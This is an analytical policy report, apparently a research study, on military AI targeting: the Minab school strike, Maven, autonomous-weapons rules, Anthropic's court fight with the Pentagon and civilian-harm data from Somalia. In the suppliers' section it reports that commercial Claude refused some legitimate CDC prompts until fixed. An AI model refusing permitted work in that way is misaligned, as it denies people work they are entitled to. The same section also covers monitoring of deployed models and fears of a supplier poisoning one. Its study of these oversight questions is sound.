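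On the available evidence, the school was on the target list because of bad record-keeping, and framing is one plausible reason why so many people left it there. Military labels should expire sooner than civilian ones, because an outdated military label can get a school bombed, while an outdated civilian label may cause a force to overlook a target. If nobody renewed a military label with fresh evidence, it could expire, and the system would then treat the building as civilian. This would build the legal presumption of civilian status into the database, but some real targets would drop off the list whenever analysts fell behind.

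### The UN finding and the American response

In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This finding is not legally binding. The mission's wider report, which also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, was based on 73 interviews, satellite images, videos and munitions analysis.

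The mission said the school was the intended point of impact, meaning that the missiles hit the building they were meant to hit. This does not imply that the planners knew children were inside. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and concluding that the US acted with "recklessness". The mission also cites civil society organisations it considered credible, which thought the most likely explanation was a failure to verify the target, including reliance on outdated intelligence.

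Lawyers who accept those facts can still disagree about whether they amount to a war crime. The mission treats recklessness as enough to make an act wilful. Before the mission reported, Just Security argued that the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and that a database error falls well short of that. It said the US had probably broken its duty to verify the target, and that a court martial for dereliction of duty was more realistic than a war crimes trial. In a court martial, prosecutors would have to connect the failure to a particular service member, which is difficult when many people handled the same wrong record.

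The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense". The State Department said it gave the report no credibility, noting that the US had withdrawn from the Council. In the statements AP quotes, neither responded to the evidence about the building. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission had written to Washington three times without a reply.

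### Changes to Maven and an unpublished inquiry

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command has also added more public information and stricter rules for refreshing planned targets. These changes address the right weakness and suggest that such warnings were technically possible before the strike.

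Maven still can't correct the official database. If it flags a wrong entry and an analyst cancels the strike, the entry may stay there for another command to use. An assessor should ask who has to change the record after a warning, and how soon.

No public test shows how many errors the new version catches. Running it on the Minab file would prove little, because the engineers had that case in mind. A better test would use other buildings that have changed from military to civilian use, mixed with real bases so that testers can count false alarms. Staff would also need to know the results, since some had relied on Maven for warnings it didn't give.

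US investigators thought as early as March that American forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon then moved the inquiry to a higher level and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that by October the main report had been nearly finished for months, but advisers to Hegseth had told staff to hold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

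## National policy and treaty proposals

The Pentagon changed Maven voluntarily after Minab and could reverse those changes. A rule that outsiders had a say in would be harder to drop. But most rules that governments have adopted or proposed for military AI cover only autonomous weapons, and leave out systems such as Maven and Lavender, which provide information to people who then make the decisions.

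### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 classifies a weapon that selects and engages its own targets as autonomous, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find possible targets, rank them and point them out to the operator.

Much depends on what counts as selecting a target. If a drone marks a truck "hostile" on a soldier's screen and attacks when he presses a key, the soldier has arguably selected the truck, even if the label is all he knows about it.

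Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research joins them for the first review and the head of acquisition for the second. The directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
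- supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against objects

The deputy head of the Pentagon can also waive the senior review, though not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

The exemptions for defensive weapons are reasonable for crews under missile attack, and they apply only to weapons that engage objects. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also covers those that engage people, so a drone that labels people as fighters and waits for a key press could skip the senior review. Maven probably falls outside the directive because it isn't itself a weapon.

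The directive binds only the Pentagon, which also interprets it. In July 2026, as the department pushed to put AI into more weapons, Tan argued for updating the directive's definitions rather than overhauling them. A small change to a definition can remove a whole class of weapons from review, so a legislator could test any revision on a hypothetical case, such as a drone told to find and attack armed men within a square kilometre. If the drone needs senior approval under the old wording but not the new, the revision has weakened the rule.

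The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive to Congress within 30 days, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Putting the directive into law would address ARI's complaint that the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote, but it still wouldn't cover Maven. The bipartisan bill on checking AI-generated targets against a non-AI source would do more to close that gap, because it applies to the target list rather than the weapon.

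### A draft in two tiers

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting elements of a possible instrument. The group works by consensus, so any one state can block proposed wording.

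The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, would ban autonomous weapons that no force could use lawfully and regulate the rest. The bans cover weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and any use in which the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and should be able to deactivate the weapon in time. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly by itself, for instance by learning during an operation.

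In two lines on bias, the draft says states should take measures "as much as possible" against unintended bias, including bias in data sets, and against automation bias. These are recommendations beyond states' legal obligations, and they set no standard, so a force that gave its operators a one-hour lecture on automation bias could say that it had complied.

Campaigners disagree with the draft about what these lines can achieve. Stop Killer Robots argues that developers can reduce algorithmic bias but never eliminate it, and that people who already face discrimination would suffer most from what remains. Article 36, a British advocacy group, points out that automation bias is a completely different issue. Algorithmic bias matters mainly when a system targets people, whereas automation bias can lead operators to approve everything, whatever the target is and even if the state has fixed its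 training data.

The draft would require each state to have internal mechanisms for reporting and investigating its own possible violations, but no international body would inspect weapons or records. It encourages states to share their legal review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

### What the experts agreed and cut in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report's definition of an autonomous weapon may be its most useful part for judging adversarial framing. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the definition before adoption, according to a United Nations transcript of that day's session.

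He distinguished a specific group of targets, which the people planning or carrying out an attack have chosen, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. If an officer finds a column of six military trucks and orders a missile to attack that column, she has chosen the group. If she instead sends a drone to attack any military truck in the valley, the drone chooses within a class, and the definition covers it. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the definition by pointing out that a person wrote the target profile.

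The definition also depends on what a system can do, regardless of its main purpose. A Patriot battery that can engage targets by itself in auto-fire mode would seem to count, even if its crews normally use manual mode. Targeting software could also count if a force connected it to drones that attack without anyone's approval, because the December draft describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. Maven would not count as long as a person orders each attack.

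But the draft doesn't define how much a person has to do to count as intervening. It covers systems that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". A government could claim that a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a name and never opens the file has intervened. A treaty with this wording might even give states a reason to add an approval button that has no effect on targeting decisions.

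Delegates discussed the result at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted that the text no longer mentioned the reliability and predictability of these weapons or traceability in their use, which the group's July 2026 draft had required. Brazil also said the report failed to recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba said the text had also lost its references to explainability and ethical considerations.

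Those were among the provisions humanitarian organisations had most wanted to keep. In its August comments on the July draft, the ICRC (2026) singled out the ban on unpredictable effects and the requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In early September, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to keep them, along with the references to bias. At least one delegation also supported the provisions on both kinds of bias, according to another United Nations transcript. Mexico said after the adoption that it would have liked firmer provisions on testing and on preventing bias, so the adopted wording is probably no stronger than the draft's.

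Losing traceability makes errors much harder to investigate. If a drone kills a shepherd, investigators need to know whether it classified him as a fighter, aimed at something next to him or malfunctioned. Without a record, they may never find out, and weapons using the same target profile can kill other shepherds.

France named further gaps, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. The United States agreed that the group had not settled when and how states should review modifications. The December draft had called for a review of any change that significantly affected how a weapon identifies or selects targets, which would have included many retrained models and lower cut-offs.

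Even the sentences that use the word "must" may add little to states' existing obligations. Turkey recorded its understanding that they only restate those obligations and that the text creates no new ones. Turkey also maintained that the group's work should not become the basis of a treaty.

### The November compromise

The Convention's parties met in November to decide what to do with the report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. On 21 November the parties instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The parties will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

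Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. Even if all 98 belong to the Convention and so make up more than three-quarters of its parties, the consensus rule allows a handful of other parties to block a protocol.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". This is fair compared with the previous mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty. Austria had warned in September that more deliberation would not resolve the remaining disputes. The new mandate gives states more time to discuss the points they removed in September, but it does not give them a new reason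 to agree on those points.

### A ban on autonomous weapons that target people

The ICRC (2026) proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and limit the others to objects that are military by nature. No force could give an autonomous weapon a target profile such as "armed man" or "member of group X". Autonomous weapons also couldn't target a house that officers use as a command post, because only its use makes it military. An air-defence system could still shoot down missiles, and a loitering munition could still attack tanks, even though tanks have people inside.

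This would keep autonomous weapons from making the most error-prone judgements, those that require interpreting behaviour to recognise a command post or a fighter without a uniform. The December draft is looser because it would only have states restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", which could include the house.

At an online consultation on 28 January 2026, the chair presented changes to the draft to campaigners and other observers (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). Human Rights Watch (2026) asked there for a ban on systems that target people, partly because of algorithmic bias. It also asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The draft included a call for human control but no clear ban on weapons without it.

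One military objection to the ban is that infantry also threaten soldiers. If a force's radio links are jammed, a drone that finishes the attack by itself may be its only way to stop an assault. But if an operator has already chosen a particular soldier or squad, the chair's reading of "specific group of targets" suggests that the drone may not be an autonomous weapon. The ban would then mainly affect drones that search for people on their own.

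Investigators could often detect a breach of this ban more easily than a lack of "appropriate" judgement. Wreckage, logs or captured control equipment may show whether the weapon carried a profile for people. But a software update can switch many drones between modes, so inspecting them before a war would prove little.

The ban would not prevent the use of Lavender, because an officer could still take a man's name from its scored list and order a pilot to bomb his house.

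### The General Assembly and the voluntary declarations

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a decision. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons. Its resolutions don't bind states, but it can adopt a treaty text for states to join. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, the Assembly adopted it by vote within a week.

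The Assembly has a separate process on military AI in general, which can include decision support. Its resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. They had no mandate to write rules, but were one of the few UN settings where governments could discuss software like Lavender without first arguing over whether it is a weapon.

Voluntary declarations also cover military AI beyond autonomous weapons. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states commit to using military AI consistently with international law, minimising unintended bias, giving systems well-defined uses, testing them throughout their life cycles and training users against automation bias. If Israel had applied these commitments to Lavender in good faith, it would have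 had to define "operative" clearly and retest the system whenever it lowered the cut-off. Israel could ignore them without breaking a law, and even an endorsing state could do the same, because the declaration has no inspections, reports or penalties.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar documents. The Hague hosted the first in 2023 and Seoul the second in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, but the United States and China did not. The summits' Global Commission had published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. It recommends that armed forces build responsibility into a system from the start and maintain it throughout the system's life. This fits the evidence that an error in a category or label is hard to catch later, but the commission can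 only advise.

Human Rights Watch criticises these initiatives for their abstract language about "responsibility", which it says could obscure states' existing obligations. The criticism is strongest where a declaration asks states only to minimise something the law forbids. It is weaker for testing and training, where the law gives little detail and a voluntary standard could add more.

### A moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting

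In its briefing for the June exchanges, Human Rights Watch joined Stop Killer Robots in asking states for an immediate moratorium on using any AI "as the basis for targeting decisions". They also asked governments to immediately disclose AI's role in their use of force. The briefing covers decision support and leaves autonomous weapons to the separate treaty campaign.

The moratorium would last until states had ensured that:

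- targeting systems do not use unreliable data or data that someone gathered in violation of human rights
- people have meaningful control, at a speed and scale within their mental capacities
- life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice
- all the systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable

The second condition is unusually concrete for a diplomatic proposal, because a force could test it by planting errors in a target list and counting how many its reviewers catch when working at full speed.

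"As the basis" is harder to interpret. Read narrowly, the phrase forbids attacking someone because software flagged him, which would have stopped the use of Lavender that Abraham's sources describe. But it could also cover any strike in which a model drew a box on a video or summarised a report. That broader reading might also forbid software that counts civilians or warns that a target file is out of date, which are among the uses most likely to save lives. A moratorium that covered nominating targets but allowed such checks would avoid this problem.

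A moratorium would not have corrected the outdated record behind the Minab strike either, though it might have left the reviewers less rushed.

Nothing binds a state to observe the moratorium, and the states that use AI most would lose the most by joining. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a breach, because an officer can consult a machine's list and then record a different reason for the strike. The demand for disclosure is easier to meet, and disclosure would help even if no state stopped using AI, because it would at least show what the software is for.

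### New limits or existing law

Russia told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide how to control them. Russia gave no evidence that these weapons could reduce harm, and showing this would require comparing their error rates with those of soldiers.

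The United States took a less absolute position in September. It praised the agreed definition and the paragraphs on control and asked for a multi-year mandate with more meeting days and expert subgroups. It also proposed that states voluntarily share how they carry out their legal obligations. In November, according to JURIST, it favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions.

India supported the agreed elements but wanted more deliberation before any new instrument. It warned against stigmatising a technology with peaceful uses and against setting up parallel rules elsewhere, and noted that states face different security conditions. China said it supported developing rules within the Convention and a mandate acceptable to all. In a 2022 paper, it had proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, with features such as being impossible to stop once started. Few armed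 forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely constrain China.

Existing law has one clear advantage over the proposed treaty because it already covers decision support and applies without an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.

Treaty supporters reply that existing duties are too general for an engineer to know what to build or an inspector to know what to check. The September talks support this argument, because the United States said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons. It is hard to argue both that the law is clear enough and that governments need years more to agree on what it requires. Still, a new treaty might not be clearer, since the same governments would have to agree on its wording.

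Participation is a more serious difficulty. Singapore, which also hopes for binding rules, warned that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that develop and use these weapons. South Africa wanted to negotiate a treaty, but inside the Convention. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is a mixed precedent. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have decided to leave because of the threat from Russia. Each had to give notice and normally wait six months, whereas a defence ministry can rewrite its own policy without anyone else's approval.

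Support for negotiations has grown. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) notes that in September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries took that view. These states could adopt a strong treaty among themselves through the General Assembly. The treaty would restrain their own forces and perhaps their suppliers, but not the armies that have used AI most heavily in Gaza and Iran.

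### Which rules reach an "enemy" label

The rules most likely to become binding do not cover wrong categories in decision-support systems, and most of the rules that do are voluntary or hard to enforce.

| Rule or proposal | Whom it binds | Covers decision support? | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Probably not | Internal reviews and reports to Congress |
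| US bill on non-AI sources | US commanders, if it passes | Yes | Records of the second source |
| Draft elements under the Convention | Nobody yet | No | Each state's own investigations |
| ICRC ban on autonomous weapons that target people | States that join a future treaty | No | Wreckage, logs and witnesses |
| Political Declaration | Nobody legally | Yes | No set procedure |
| Human Rights Watch moratorium | Nobody, unless states adopt it | Yes | Government disclosure or leaks |
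| Existing law of war | Everyone who fights | Yes | Investigations, usually after people have died |

Some software labels every vehicle "friend" or "enemy", with no label for civilians. If an officer approves each strike, this software falls outside the Geneva definition, and Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't require senior review of it. If the software labeled a baker's van "enemy", the US bill would require the officer to check that against another source. This might save the baker, but the software would still have no civilian label.

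A short rule aimed at this fault could require any software that proposes targets to be able to return "civilian" and "unknown", and require the force to treat "unknown" as civilian. The system would also have to log each label, the cut-off in use and the name of whoever approved the strike. An inspector could check the list of labels before a war, without secret intelligence about any target, and use the logs to check the rest afterwards. A government could put these terms into its own targeting orders now, without waiting for the experts in Geneva to finish drafting.

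## Limits set by the companies that supply the models

A company that supplies a model can set its own limits on how the model is used, without a treaty or a law. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government went to court over two such limits. The case also made public how little control a supplier has over its model once it runs on a classified network.

### What a supplier can control

Most suppliers have a usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with the model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Neither side disputed that this limit was purely contractual. Anthropic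 had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

A negotiated contract clause may give the supplier a stronger right to sue or end the deal, but the supplier still has to learn of a breach, and on a classified network the evidence is secret. The Pentagon also got Claude through other companies' platforms, so those companies were the ones that agreed to the policy.

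Trained refusals work even on a network with no outside connection, because they are part of the model. But they can respond only to information the model is given. An officer's request to sort 300 vehicles by speed and heading doesn't show whether a drone will attack the first vehicle on the list without anyone's approval. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Pentagon used a separate version, Claude Gov, tailored to national security work.

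Commercial Claude also has software that detects harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited version that records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene. Anthropic can't see the scores. A government inspector with clearance could perhaps use them to find suspicious requests, although a score wouldn't show what happened to the target.

Supplier staff who have clearance and work alongside the users may notice a forbidden use and object. However, they see only what the customer shows them, and secrecy rules would keep them from telling the public.

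A supplier's last resort is withdrawal, but Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The company can refuse to supply the next version, but the old copy keeps working. A government may also resist a withdrawal, as the Pentagon threatened to do in this dispute.

### From contract talks to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance of Americans that AI makes possible.

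On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

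Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The war with Iran began on 28 February.

The formal designation followed on 3 March and rested on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March. In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reaffirmed its designation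 in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the company's conduct did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the court's opinion in detail.

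| Point | California court | D.C. appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2011 law on Pentagon purchases | A 2018 law on federal purchases |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must there be a hostile motive? | Yes, the law is about sabotage and subversion | No |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was it lawful to give notice afterwards? | No | Yes, because the matter was urgent |
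| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

Much of the difference between the two results comes from the wording of the laws. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. The courts did disagree about the government's motive, and Lin's evidence on that point is hard to dismiss. The day after the designation, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

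On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It argued that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The September ruling remains in force for now.

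### Is a supplier's influence a security risk?

The Pentagon's first argument was that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He cited an Anthropic executive who had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record link the executive's question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

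The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, because it had no evidence that the company could reach a deployed model. It argued instead that Anthropic could "poison" a future version. This concern is more serious because a force can't keep an old model forever. The appeals majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

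As a safeguard, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing the answers with those of earlier models and people. These tests would probably reveal a model that refused to plan strikes, but they might miss a slight change in how it ranks targets. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so this concern applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic. Anthropic differed by openly insisting on limits, and a company planning secret sabotage would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet.

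The 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, the appeals court's majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. The court therefore did not need to find a risk of sabotage. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that, under this reading, a contractor would be a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce its own restrictions.

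Her objection points to a difficulty in relying on suppliers to restrain armies. A ban that Anthropic can't enforce poses little risk to commanders, but it also does little to protect civilians. Training the same ban into the model might protect some people, but under the majority's reading it would also be stronger evidence of a supply-chain risk. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

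### Who should set the limits

The government's democratic argument is stronger than its technical one. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose a company's chief executive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. If he is right, a commander under attack might have had to wait for a company's permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

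In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier the military depends on should not reserve control over lawful uses, but he accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Both sides therefore agreed that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere and that Anthropic could refuse to sell. In May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply have stopped buying (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The government's lawyer replied that the government had needed to act quickly.

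Anthropic's best argument is about reliability. A developer has seen its model fail in tests that customers never ran, and it has good reason not to sell the model for a lethal task if it thinks the model is unfit. But outsiders can't easily tell a technical judgement from a moral one, and Anthropic gave both kinds of reason. It told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough, and it told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". If Anthropic had published the error rates behind its reliability claim, Congress could have judged that claim separately.

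A promise to follow the law and Pentagon policy still allows some autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. Legislators could set a firmer limit that would bind every supplier.

### What other suppliers promise

A company can also drop its limits without any vote. In 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both pledges from its AI principles in February 2025. The newer text refers more generally to human oversight and widely accepted principles of international law.

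OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. When it announced its own agreement for classified work at the end of February 2026, it said it too ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It planned to run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with security-cleared employees involved. This would give OpenAI more ways to notice misuse than Anthropic had with Claude Gov.

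The contract wording that OpenAI released allowed all lawful purposes. It barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This is narrower than Anthropic's ban and adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules. In a leaked memo to staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just won the contract. No public test shows whether the layer works.

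Hegseth's January order probably matters more than any of these published principles, since it applies to every supplier's contract. An assessor should therefore ask for the clause in the signed contract, and ask which version of the model it covers and who can see the logs. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Whether these limits touch the "enemy" label

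Suppose a language model reads intercepted messages from a foreign town and lists 500 people as "likely operatives". An officer spends 20 seconds on each name and approves the strikes. Neither of Anthropic's bans seems to forbid this, because the people are not Americans and a human approved every strike. Anthropic's policy also expressly allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. OpenAI's announced limits would not clearly forbid this use either.

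The bans cover who is put under surveillance and whether a person makes the final decision, but not how the model decides that someone is a threat, which is where adversarial framing enters. The surveillance ban itself divides people into one's own side and others, since it protects only Americans.

Amodei applied his argument about reliability to lethal autonomy, but it could also apply to threat detection. If tests showed that Claude often mistakes shopkeepers for operatives, Anthropic would have the same reason to refuse that work.

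A supplier could also improve the labels without forbidding any operation. It could train the model to keep "contents unknown" in a summary, to answer "unknown" when the evidence is weak, and to list signs that a person is a civilian. The model would still behave this way on a disconnected network. The Pentagon could check for these behaviors in the tests it already runs before deployment, for example by adding cases with the two sides swapped. Such training would also be harder to portray as a veto, because the commander would still decide.

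The customer could undo such training by instructing the model to choose the most likely hostile label, or another company's software could remove the word "unknown" before it reached the screen. Palantir's reply on Minab was that it was not responsible for the underlying data, which is a reason for the contract to specify which company must ensure that users see the model's uncertainty.

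## Whether civilian harm falls

A supplier can train a model to keep the words "contents unknown" in a summary, and a military can test whether it does, but neither step shows whether fewer civilians die. Finding out would require counting civilian deaths, establishing which strikes used AI, and comparing those strikes with similar ones that didn't. No one has made such a comparison public.

### The claim that AI spares civilians

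Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The Israeli military makes a similar claim for the Gospel. Many of the people who built and used Maven seem to have believed that it helped protect civilians. Katrina Manson said in an interview reposted by techyes that many of Maven's military operators were motivated by a wish to save American lives and reduce civilian harm.

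Software that identifies targets more accurately could plausibly reduce civilian harm. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. If software halved the number of misidentifications and nothing else changed, it would prevent about a quarter of all such incidents, and perfect identification would prevent half.

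There is little evidence for the claim. Palantir's quoted reply contains no error rates or casualty counts. In 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer described a different advantage of Maven: "The benefit that you get from algorithms is speed".

Better detection can also lead to civilian deaths. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, describes the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle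 but could not identify the people in it.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached a US special forces base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compares the two years before that date with the two years after, using Airwars' records of strikes that local or other sources attributed to the United States.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
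| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, about 35 more than in the earlier period. The remaining 19 or so of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the higher toll per strike.

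The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to slightly more than one in five (about 32 of 153). If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four, so the rise is weak evidence that the risk increased.

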